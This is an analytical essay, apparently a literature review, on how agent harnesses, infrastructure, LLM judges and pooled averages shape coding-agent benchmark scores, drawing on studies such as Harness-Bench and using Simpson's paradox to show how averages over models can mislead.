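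The choice of version had a large effect when context space was short. When Qwen3.6 had a wide context window, the two versions performed similarly on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and the version that shortened old results kept an advantage only on FeatureBench. This suggests that the effect of a harness can depend on how much context space the model has, because shortening old results helps a model whose window is nearly full and makes little difference to one with plenty of space left.

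The second version also responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled, so part of the effect could come from that response rather than from shortening. Lewis also tried other limits on the length of old results, running each once on 15 tasks. With the original limits, Qwen3.6 solved 6 tasks in one run and 7 in another. It solved 5 with the limits halved and 4 with them doubled. No variant Lewis tried beat the original for this model, but with so few tasks and runs, differences of one to three tasks are weak evidence about the best setting.

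Trimming the context can make a run longer, as logs from Harness-Bench show. In 38 of 237 inspected runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Nanobot, the harness replaced tool results with a notice before the model had seen them. In one repair task, the model's past reasoning in the context grew from about 66,000 to 143,000 characters, while tool results shrank from 17,000 to 3,800. The model kept rereading small pieces of source code and made its first edit only at request 46. It needed 67 requests, compared with 12 in Codex and 14 in Goose. This trimming rule would probably cause fewer problems for a model that writes less reasoning.

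Closely related models can also behave very differently in the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 38 requests per task in Nanobot and between 9 and 15 in the other six harnesses. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 10 and 11 in Nanobot. Sol made more than 40 requests on 85 of the 274 tasks, and the other two never did. The request counts alone are not enough to identify the cause of the difference.

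The largest published effect of this kind with a frontier model is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness sends the model only the visible text of its earlier replies. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's conversation format, which also returns the model's earlier reasoning, and summarises old turns instead of dropping them.

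The model was the same in both harnesses, so the 37-point gap comes from the harness. The two scores cannot separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from the effect of the summaries. According to *When the harness decides success*, one provider credits its model's gain to both features and reports only their combined effect.

The gap also does not show that the Provider Adapter suits GPT-6 Astra better than it suits other models. Testing this would require running several models in both harnesses and comparing their gains. The gains may well differ, because a model that relies heavily on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards it. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the Standard score when it compares models, which keeps conditions equal but may understate what a model can do with its provider's features.

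### Familiarity from training

One popular explanation is that models work best in their developer's own harness. The developer can train a model on runs from that harness, which gives it practice with the harness's tool names and action format. The developer can also adjust the harness's prompts to suit the model. Qwen's calls for a missing `read` tool are consistent with the training explanation, though the logs do not show where this behavior came from. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AgencyBench, in which proprietary models performed best in their developers' own agent software.

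Harness-Bench's own data can test this, because they include three OpenAI models run in both OpenAI's harness (Codex) and a competitor's (Anthropic's Claude Code). The table shows each model's score in Codex minus its score in Claude Code, so a positive number means the model scored higher in Codex. The averages are simple means of these differences.

| Model | 274 general tasks | 26 tasks with images and other media |
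|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.8 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −1.8 | +12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −2.2 | +4.2 |
| Average of the three OpenAI models | −1.9 | +5.7 |
| Average of the other models | +1.2 | −15.9 |

On the general tasks, all three OpenAI models scored higher in Claude Code than in Codex, which ranked sixth of the seven harnesses for Sol and Terra and fifth for Luna. Each difference between Claude Code and Codex could be due to chance, given margins of error of about 3.5 points and one run per task. The results therefore show only that any advantage for Codex was too small to appear, not that Claude Code is better for these models.

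If the hypothesis is right, Codex should help OpenAI's models more than it helps others. Comparing the two harnesses directly doesn't quite test this, because Claude Code might be better for every model. The seven models from neither OpenAI nor Anthropic scored 1.2 points higher in Codex than in Claude Code on average, while OpenAI's models scored 1.9 points lower. This is the opposite of the prediction, although Kimi-K3 alone accounts for much of the seven models' average.

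Unlike the general tasks, the 26 tasks with images and other media give the hypothesis some support. On these, Codex was the best of the seven harnesses for Sol and Terra and the second best for Luna, while three of the four other models tested did far worse in Codex than in Claude Code. The sample is very small, but the hypothesis may hold for some types of work and not others. On the general tasks, the result depends slightly on the measure. Sol earned full credit on 24.8% of tasks in Codex and 23.0% in Claude Code, although its mean score was lower in Codex.

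Harness-Bench did not test any Claude models, so it cannot show whether they do better in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 only in Codex CLI and a DeepSeek model only in DeepSeek's own harness. A model can do very well in another company's harness. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax M3 scored 87.0% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, while GPT-5.5 scored 76.0% there.

That result does not rule out an effect of familiarity, because Codex CLI is open source and other companies can also train their models on runs from it. Some developers already train models in several harnesses. A shared developer is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model was trained in a given harness. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model in different harnesses, then test every copy in every harness.

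### Hardware, time limits and providers

Some apparent matches between models and harnesses come from the conditions they run in. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment that ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied only the memory and processor limits. Success rates were 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Without limits, fewer runs crashed, and agents could use approaches that need more memory, such as installing large software libraries.

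Tight limits should therefore hurt models that use heavy tools more than models that write lean code. Anthropic's experiment isolates the effect of the limits, but it used only one model, so it cannot show how much that effect varies between models.

Time limits can also favour some pairings of model and harness. On LOCA-Bench, Zhang and colleagues counted how many of Kimi K2.7's 300 runs in each harness ended in a timeout or something similar. Kimi had 235 such failures and a success rate of 8.3% in DeepAgents, 154 and 34.3% in Pi CLI, 120 and 27.7% in OpenCode, and none and 54.0% in Codex CLI. Codex CLI's advantage for Kimi on this benchmark may come partly from finishing in time.

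How quickly a model responds depends on the servers as well as the model and the harness. Zhang and colleagues ran Kimi on their own hardware and used DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview through DeepSeek's official service. In DeepAgents, DeepSeek validly completed 95% of its LOCA-Bench runs and Kimi 16%. The different servers could account for some of that gap, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the models' own behaviour.

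Providers can affect scores as well as speed. Epoch AI relayed a report that the same MiniMax model's tau-bench score differed by 23 points between two programming interfaces. If evaluators reach each model through a different provider, a problem with one provider looks like a weakness of the model. If the problem appears only with features that one harness uses, it looks like a poor match between the model and that harness. Evaluators can check this directly by running the same model and harness through a second provider.

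### Graders whose errors depend on the agent

Many benchmarks use a language model as a judge, and the judge's mistakes can also create score differences between pairings. Suppose agents A and B each solve 50% of the tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct solutions from both. If it also wrongly accepts 10% of A's failures and 20% of B's, the measured success rate is 50% for A (45 + 5) and 55% for B (45 + 10), although the agents are equally good.

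Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, expresses the general case as

judged difference = *J* × true difference + δ,

where *J* is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect ones, both measured on the first agent. In the example, *J* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The term δ (delta) is the part of the judged difference that comes from the judge treating the two agents differently, here five points. If the judge's error rates are the same for both agents, δ is zero and the judge only shrinks the gap, so a true lead of ten points appears as eight. If the error rates differ, δ can enlarge the gap, hide it or reverse it.

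Li tested this on 35 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all using the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. Three language models judged the submitted patches for 250 tasks, and Li compared their verdicts with the benchmark's test results. For all three judges, the error rate depended on which agent had written the patch, even among patches for the same task with the same test result. The judges were also more likely to accept failed patches from more capable agents. The same pattern appeared in a later check with eight configurations of another harness, OpenHands.

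Correcting for the judge's errors can make results less accurate. A common method estimates the judge's error rates on one agent's labelled runs and applies them to another agent. In the example, correcting B's score with A's error rates gives (55 − 10)/0.8, or about 56%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 55%. In Li's coding data, correcting the newer agent's score with the older agent's error rates raised the error in the comparison between the two agents from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends checking a sample of current runs from both agents instead.

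The tests are not perfect either, so some patches that the judges seemed to accept wrongly may have been correct. Li also studied two customer-service agents on tau-bench, where the official score is based on the final state of a database. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between the agents because it penalised a procedural habit that doesn't affect the official score.

Harness-Bench avoids this problem by scoring its tasks with programs. VitaBench, the benchmark of simulated services in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, uses DeepSeek-V3.2 both to play the customer and to grade the runs. On VitaBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview trailed MiniMax M3 by 4.0 points in OpenCode and led it by 4.0 in Codex CLI. If the judge favoured DeepSeek V4 by five points in both harnesses, then without that bias MiniMax M3 would lead in both, by 9.0 points in OpenCode and 1.0 in Codex CLI.

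A constant bias of this kind could therefore produce the reversal, but not the eight-point change in the gap, for which the judge's bias would have to differ between the harnesses as well. Zhang and colleagues' confidence intervals reflect the choice of tasks and do not cover errors by the judge. Having people grade a sample of runs from all four pairings would show whether the reversal is real.

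## Whether the model or the harness matters more

Published results conflict on whether the model or the harness matters more. In one 2026 experiment, the variance between harnesses was nearly eight times the variance between models. In an analysis of 54 benchmarks from the same year, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. Much of the conflict arises because the experiment compared similar models in very different harnesses, while the analysis included both frontier models and much weaker ones.

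### The argument for the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the choice of harness often explains at least as much of the variation in scores as the choice of model. They limit the claim to frontier models of similar capability and to long tasks, which take many steps of tool use, error recovery and context management. They accept that the model may matter more if one model is far stronger than the rest.

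Their argument starts from the fact that a score measures a model and harness together, though leaderboards usually credit it to the model. A model receives only the context that the harness builds, and retains nothing between steps unless the harness supplies it. They infer that the harness controls three things that decide the outcome of long runs: whether the agent keeps moving towards its goal, how fast relevant information drops out of the context, and how many steps pass between an error and the feedback that could correct it. On this account, a better model makes fewer errors but does not improve how the agent responds to them.

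The last premise is the empirical claim that changing the harness while keeping the model fixed often changes scores by more than the gaps between leading models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that model comparisons are valid only if evaluators disclose the harness and either use the same one for every model or vary it systematically.

The premise about error recovery is doubtful, because the response to errors depends on the model as well as the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* reports that models start almost all repairs themselves, and that the outcome often depends on whether the harness returns a failure as feedback the model can use. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how fully and quickly agents recovered after a change that lowered their score. Seven models in the same harness earned between 32% and 71% of the possible credit. The lowest figure rests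 on little data, but the next lowest was 52%.

A harness can also be essential to every run yet explain little of the variation in scores, if the harnesses in use work about equally well. Any argument that the harness matters more therefore has to be based on measured scores.

### Where the published figures come from

Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected cases in which the harness changed and the model stayed the same. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point range among the six leading models in SEAL. These figures come from a leaderboard page that Morph published in March 2026. Using only the top six models from a longer list makes the harness look more important relative to the model, because those six were bound to have similar scores.

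On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a set of coding tasks in a coding harness and 34% in a general-purpose one. The differences of 11 and 15 points on SWE-bench Verified come from Epoch AI. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Grok 4 scored 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72–75% in a harness from its developer, xAI. For these figures, they cite a page by the evaluation company Vals AI and an Anthropic post about a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

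Several other reports come from people who set out to improve a harness. A LangChain post reports raising a Terminal-Bench 2.0 score from 52.8% to 66.5%, and a paper on automated harness improvement reports a rise from 69.7% to 77.0% on the same benchmark. The software company Vercel reports that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when it cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2. These cases show how much a better harness can add, but they are a poor guide to the effect of a typical switch between harnesses, because people are more likely to publish changes that worked.

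### Similar models in very different harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran a crossed experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per model-harness pairing. They chose three models that scored within 0.8 points of each other on a public coding leaderboard, and built three very different harnesses. The minimal harness kept the full history and did not retry failed tool calls or check the agent's work. The improved one compressed the history, shortened the tool descriptions and retried failed calls. The full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. The table shows success rates in percent.

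| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The variance of a model's scores across the three harnesses averages 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance of a harness's scores across the three models (2.37).

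Both figures include the interaction between model and harness. Separating it out gives a variance of 16.7 for the harness averages, 0.6 for the model averages, and 1.8 for the interaction, so the harness averages account for about 88% of the variance among the nine scores.

This result depends heavily on which models and harnesses are included. Without the minimal harness, the ratio drops from 7.8 to 3.3. Adding a much weaker model would lower it further. The restriction to comparable models also affects the ratio, because if "comparable" means that the models have similar scores, the variance between them is small partly by definition. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of comparability that is independent of the harness, and they do not claim that the ratio holds elsewhere. They say that finding more variance between comparable models than between harnesses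 would refute their thesis.

They also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons of two models across two harnesses. Three involve a gap of half a point, which is one successful run out of 200, and the others involve gaps of 2 to 5 points. If two models disagree on 15 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is nearly 4 points, so any of these reversals could be due to chance. The evidence that the full harness beats the minimal one is much stronger, because all three models gained between 8.5 and 13 points.

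A harness that helps every model equally leaves their ranking unchanged, so a large harness effect does not by itself make the ranking unreliable. The ranking becomes misleading when the models run in different harnesses, which is why it matters to disclose the harness used for each model. It also becomes misleading when the harness effect differs between models by amounts that are large compared with the gaps between their scores.

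### Unequal models on 54 benchmarks

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that the model has more influence on results than the harness. They converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format and tested eight models on 54 of them, with 6,627 tasks and three runs per task. They ran every model both in Terminus-2 and in the harness made by the model's developer (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). They also selected 82 hard tasks for a new benchmark, Harbor-Index, on which no model-harness pairing they tested scored above 30%. The ratio of 5.2 comes from the 54 benchmarks, not from these 82 tasks.

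The ratio is based on a *linear mixed model*, a statistical model that here predicts each score as a sum:

score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + *u*_b + error

Here μ is an overall baseline, αₘ is the effect of model *m*, βₕ is the effect of harness *h*, and *u*_b adjusts for the difficulty of benchmark *b*. These benchmark adjustments are *random intercepts*, meaning they are treated as random draws from a population of benchmarks. Benchmark difficulty accounts for about 75% of the variance in scores, so leaving it out would make the other effects much harder to detect. The highest and lowest model effects differ by 0.451, and the highest and lowest harness effects by 0.087, or about 45 and 9 percentage points if scores run from 0 to 1.

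The formula has no term for the interaction between model and harness, so it assumes that a harness adds the same amount to every model's score. Suppose switching from harness X to harness Y raises one model's score by ten points and lowers another's by ten. The estimated difference between the harnesses would be zero. The range of estimated harness effects can therefore be small even when the choice of harness has a large effect on individual models.

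The experiment also limits what an interaction term could show, because only GPT models ran in Codex, only Claude models in Claude Code and only Gemini models in Gemini CLI. With complete data, the estimated advantage of Codex over Terminus-2 is the average gain of the three GPT models. An interaction term could show whether one GPT model gained more than another, but not whether Codex is a better harness in general or just suits GPT models. The ratio of 5.2 therefore cannot show whether the models would rank the same in a different harness.

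The result also falls outside the limits that Zhang, Xu and colleagues set for their thesis. The eight models range from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and some of the benchmarks consist of questions that Shi and colleagues adapted for agents. There are also twice as many models as harnesses, and a larger group tends to have a wider range. This difference in number matters little, though, because for random draws from a normal distribution, the average range of eight values is only about 1.4 times that of four.

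Even a nine-point range across harnesses could change the order of the top models on a leaderboard. The six leading models on SWE-bench Pro span only 4.9 points, though this figure and the nine-point range come from different tasks.

### Frontier models on long tasks

A better test of the thesis would use strong models, long tasks and harnesses that people actually use. Li, Yang and colleagues come close with 36 research and engineering tasks that have time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The agent improves a working but inefficient solution, and its score from 0 to 1 depends on how the result compares with the starting version and an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code each attempted every task three times in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in their own developer's harness, which for Claude Opus 4.7 is also Claude Code.

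Claude Opus 4.7 came first, GPT-5.5 second and Kimi third in all three settings. GPT-5.5's average score was 0.019 higher in its developer's harness than in Claude Code, and 0.014 higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code. Kimi's gains were about three times as large, at 0.055 and 0.046, so there are signs that the harness affects some models more than others. These gains were too small to change the ranking. In Claude Code, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 0.076.

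The ranking was also the same when Li, Yang and colleagues scored each model by its best run on each task, but this is weaker evidence that the ranking is stable. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by only 0.018 in Claude Code, while the largest difference between harnesses for any one model was 0.035. A harness effect of that size could have reversed the order.

*Finding the Right Fit* reports a much less stable ranking on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude beat GPT in the OpenHands harness but lost to it in three others, by up to 30 points. A ranking of frontier models on long tasks therefore may not hold in another harness.

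### Changing the harness and repeating the run

*What Does a Harness Buy?* compares the effect of changing the harness with that of repeating a run, using seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. It measures the percentage of 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose result switched between pass and fail from one run to another. The median was 13% when nothing changed, 13% when only the harness changed and 26% when only the model changed. Many of these switches cancelled out, so the overall scores moved less.

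By this measure, a typical change of harness had no more effect than a rerun, though the median hides larger effects that the paper reports for particular models. The models also performed very differently, with Claude Opus 5.5 passing 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passing 10 to 15. But all three harnesses were working products, unlike the deliberately bare one that Zhang, Xu and colleagues built.

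*What Does a Harness Buy?* also cites the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, on which scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Most of those results come from single runs.

### Scores and costs

A harness may have little effect on the score but a large effect on the number of tokens used per solved task. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For each pairing of model and harness, it divided the total tokens used, including those from failed runs, by the number of tasks solved.

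| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved (%) | MiniMax M2.5: solved (%) | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 38 | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50 | 46 | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50 | 46 | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses with the same model, and by 4 to 10 points between models with the same harness. With 50 tasks, these differences are too uncertain to show whether the model or the harness matters more. The interval for the largest difference between harnesses, for example, runs from −18 to 0 points.

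The difference in tokens is far larger. OpenCode's total is about 40 times Goose's for both models, but part of that gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK include text that the provider had cached from earlier steps, while Goose reports only a single total. For Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's total works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for prompts that contain instructions, tool definitions and a growing history, so it may leave out text that Goose sent repeatedly. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes.

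Other experiments found much smaller differences. On the general tasks in Harness-Bench, OpenCode used at most 3.7 times as many tokens per task as Goose with any of the ten models, and with two it used fewer. *What Does a Harness Buy?* calculated costs from token counts and list prices. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, but with Claude Opus 5.5 the difference was less than 10%.

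Even the direction of the harness's effect can depend on the model. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, moving from the minimal to the full harness lowered the total cost for GPT-5.4 from $34 to $23 but raised it for GLM-5.1 from $13 to $21.

Token counts also leave out the price of each token, which depends on the model. In OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol used about 20% more tokens per Harness-Bench task than GPT-5.6 Luna but cost 15 times as much ($0.296 versus $0.020). The choice of harness had a smaller effect on cost in this case. For Sol, the most expensive of the seven harnesses cost about 3.5 times as much as the cheapest.

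### Two answers from one table

Yao and colleagues' general-task scores for Harness-Bench can support the view that the model matters more or that the harness does, depending on which models and harnesses one includes. The table below shows the difference between the highest and lowest model averages, and between the highest and lowest harness averages, for five selections from the same data.

| Models | Harnesses | Range of model averages | Range of harness averages |
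|---|---|---|---|
| The three GPT-5.6 models | All seven | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| The three GPT-5.6 models | All except Nanobot | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| All except Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B | All seven | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| All ten | All seven | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| All ten | All except Goose and Nanobot | 12.2 | 1.5 |

Among the GPT-5.6 models, the harness seems to matter more, but only because of Nanobot. Among all ten models, the model matters more, largely because Gemma and Qwen scored much lower than the rest. Qwen did very poorly in Goose and Nanobot, which lowers its own average and the averages of those two harnesses. This widens the range of both model and harness averages, so both ranges partly reflect an interaction between Qwen and those two harnesses.

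The first row also compares three models with seven harnesses, which favours the harnesses. The standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, depends less on how many items are compared. It is 1.8 points for the three model averages and 1.7 for the seven harness averages, so the apparent advantage of the harness disappears.

Comparing ranges is therefore useful only for a particular set of options. A team that has ruled out Nanobot and is choosing among the three GPT-5.6 models has more to gain on average from choosing the right model than the right harness. A team committed to GPT-5.6 Sol and considering all seven harnesses faces a 6.6-point difference between the best and the worst, most of which it can avoid by not choosing Nanobot.

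## How an average over models can mislead

A *pooled average* combines the results of several models into one number. Examples include the harness averages in the Harness-Bench table and a claim that a new tool "adds three points" based on an experiment with five models. Pooled averages can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. The averages being compared may cover different mixes of models, one model may account for most of the result, opposite effects in different models may cancel out, or an averaged curve may not match the curve of any individual model.

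### Different mixes of models

Suppose evaluators test two harnesses, A and B, with the same strong model and the same weak one, but with different numbers of runs. These numbers are invented:

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 75% of 100 runs | 70% of 400 runs |
| Weak model | 35% of 400 runs | 30% of 100 runs |
| All runs | 43% of 500 runs | 62% of 500 runs |

Harness A is five points better with each model but 19 points worse overall. The weak model made four fifths of the runs in A, and the strong model made four fifths of the runs in B:

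A: 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 35 = 43

B: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62

The 19-point gap therefore reflects the difference between the models more than the difference between the harnesses. If both models counted equally, A would score 55% and B 50%.

Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into groups. Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule described the effect around 1900, but the name comes from a 1951 paper by Simpson. In Simpson's example, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recovered. Yet treated patients recovered more often among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The overall rates were equal because women, who recovered less often than men, made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only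 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

In a well-known real case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants to graduate study in 1973. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter on fitting models to data from groups of people, shows figures for four departments, each of which admitted women at a slightly or much higher rate than men. Women had applied mainly to the departments that rejected most applicants.

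A full reversal requires an uneven mix of models, and the models must differ enough that the results for A and B overlap. In the invented example, they overlap because B with the strong model beats A with the weak one. If A's worst result were better than B's best, no mix could put B ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which reversals occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. That rate may not apply to leaderboards, because people may run their strongest models mainly in the harness they like best. An uneven mix can also exaggerate or shrink a gap without reversing it.

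Averages over models can mislead when a leaderboard hasn't run every model in every harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) lists how many pairings of model and harness the Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers on each of its nine benchmarks. On USACO, a set of programming competition problems, it has 13 models and two harnesses but only 14 of the 26 possible pairings, so just one model ran in both harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of 24 models did. Comparing the harnesses' average scores on these benchmarks therefore means comparing two almost entirely different sets of models. The comparison is much safer on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, because 10 of its 13 models ran in both harnesses.

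A full grid with the same weights for both harnesses removes the problem. If model *m* has weight *w*ₘ in both averages, then

A's average − B's average = Σ *w*ₘ (A's score with *m* − B's score with *m*).

If both harnesses' averages use the same model weights, the difference between the averages is a weighted average of the differences for individual models, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. A harness that is better for every model must therefore also be better on average. The weights don't have to be equal, though that is the simplest choice.

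This guarantee covers differences between success rates, but not every measure of an effect. Many statistical models use *odds*, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Suppose A and B solve 90% and 80% of tasks with a strong model, and 20% and 10% with a weak one (again invented numbers). With each model, the odds of success are 2.25 times as high in A as in B. Averaged over the two models, the success rates are 55% and 45%, which makes the odds only about 1.5 times as high. This ratio is lower than the ratio for either model, even though the two models have equal weight.

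If some models ran in only one of the two harnesses, analysts can drop them and give each remaining model the same weight in both averages. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) applies this method to groups of tasks, such as the code repositories in SWE-bench, calling the groups with data for every agent their *common support* and the reweighting *direct standardization*. In a simulation with very uneven numbers of tasks from four benchmarks, giving the benchmarks equal weight cut the average error from 1.84 to 1.28 percentage points.

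On USACO, keeping only the shared models would leave one model, whose scores are weak evidence about the others. A statistical model can estimate the missing scores instead, but only under an assumption about them, such as that a harness adds the same amount to every model's score. Hardy and colleagues warn that such methods produce estimates even for comparisons with little data.

### One model drives the average

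Some models can affect an average more than others even when all are weighted equally. The table shows two comparisons between harnesses on Harness-Bench's general tasks, given as differences, in points, between the mean scores that Yao and colleagues report.

| Model | OpenCode minus Goose | Claude Code minus Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.5 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −2.6 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −1.4 | +2.2 |
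| GLM-5.3 | +2.4 | +0.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.9 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.3 | −3.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | +2.5 | −5.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +6.6 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +39.2 | −0.8 |
| Average | +4.9 | −0.3 |

Averaged over the ten models, OpenCode scores 67.4 and Goose 62.5, a difference of about five points. Only Gemma and Qwen gained that much when switched from Goose to OpenCode. Four models scored lower in OpenCode, and the other four gained less than three points.

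Qwen's 39.2-point gain adds 3.9 points to the ten-model average (39.2/10), or 80% of OpenCode's lead over Goose. Without Qwen, OpenCode averages 67.6 and Goose 66.5, so the lead shrinks from 4.9 points to 1.1. Removing Qwen also moves Goose from sixth of the seven harnesses, where it was more than three points behind fifth place, to fifth, where it is practically level with Codex and slightly ahead of Claude Code.

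On the 71 error-recovery tasks, a few models determine which harness has the higher average. OpenCode leads Goose by 5.5 points over all ten models but trails by 0.6 points without Gemma and Qwen. The result also depends on the measure. Eight of the ten models earned full credit on a larger share of tasks in Goose, and Goose's average share is also higher.

Qwen's result still belongs in the analysis, because Qwen did badly in Goose and anyone who plans to use Qwen needs to know that. But it is a mistake to describe a problem with one pairing as a general weakness of Goose. OpenCode's 1.1-point lead without Qwen is the average for a different set of models, so it isn't OpenCode's true advantage either.

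The median is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. OpenCode's median lead across the ten models is 1.4 points, which is closer to its lead on most of them. But the median would be the same if Qwen had lost four points in Goose instead of 39, so it doesn't show the size of that loss, which is the most important fact in the column.

### Opposite effects cancel

The choice between Claude Code and Codex can change a model's score by several points even though the average difference is small. In the last column of the table, Claude Code trails Codex by an average of only 0.3 points, and no single model dominates that average. But the three GPT-5.6 models scored 1.8 to 2.2 points higher in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 3.5 points lower and Kimi-K3 5.1 lower. Ignoring direction, the differences average 1.8 points.

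Some or all of these differences may be due to chance. Checking this takes a separate analysis, because the average would be close to zero both if the harness had no effect on any model and if large gains and losses happened to balance.

An average over models can be small because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. On the 26 Harness-Bench tasks with images and other media, Codex beat OpenCode by an average of 2.4 points over seven models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 26.3 points higher in Codex, while Kimi-K3 scored 36.3 points lower. The differences for individual models are very uncertain with so few tasks, but the small average is not evidence that the two harnesses are interchangeable.

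People sometimes call this Simpson's paradox as well. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The overall results showed no such side effect, but separate results for ambiguous contexts showed significant harm for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox. But in the strict form of the paradox, the effect has the same direction in every group and the opposite direction in the total. Weighting the models equally rules out that reversal, but the effects of models that respond in opposite ways can still cancel out.

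Testing more models doesn't solve the problem either. It makes the average more precise, so researchers may become more confident that the effect is zero when it is positive for half the models and negative for the other half.

An average over tasks can mislead in the same way, even for a single model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores in Codex and OpenCode differed by only 0.57 points. It earned full credit on 49 tasks in both harnesses, on 25 tasks only in Codex and on 31 only in OpenCode. Some of these 56 differences would probably also appear between two runs of the model in the same harness. Hardy and colleagues also found, on other benchmarks, that changing the harness can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score.

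### A curve that no model follows

Averages can also misrepresent how performance changes, for example as tasks get longer. Suppose five models each solve every task up to a certain length and fail every longer one, with limits of 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and four hours.

| Task length | Models that succeed | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 20 minutes | 4 of 5 | 80% |
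| 45 minutes | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 90 minutes | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 3 hours | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 6 hours | 0 of 5 | 0% |

In this example, each model always succeeds on tasks up to a certain length and always fails on longer ones. The pooled success rate instead declines gradually, which wrongly suggests that each agent becomes a little less reliable as tasks get longer. If each agent had a 60% chance of completing a 45-minute task, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success to 84% (1 − 0.4²). But a second attempt changes nothing here, because three models always succeed at that length and two always fail.

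Psychologists encountered this problem when they averaged learning curves over many people or animals. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* demonstrates it with 100 simulated learners. Each learner performs at chance level until a sudden insight, then improves quickly at a steady rate, but the timing of the insight varies widely between learners. The average curve rises smoothly from the first trial, although no individual learner improves that way. The simulation closely matches a 1953 experiment in which rats learned to distinguish levels of brightness.

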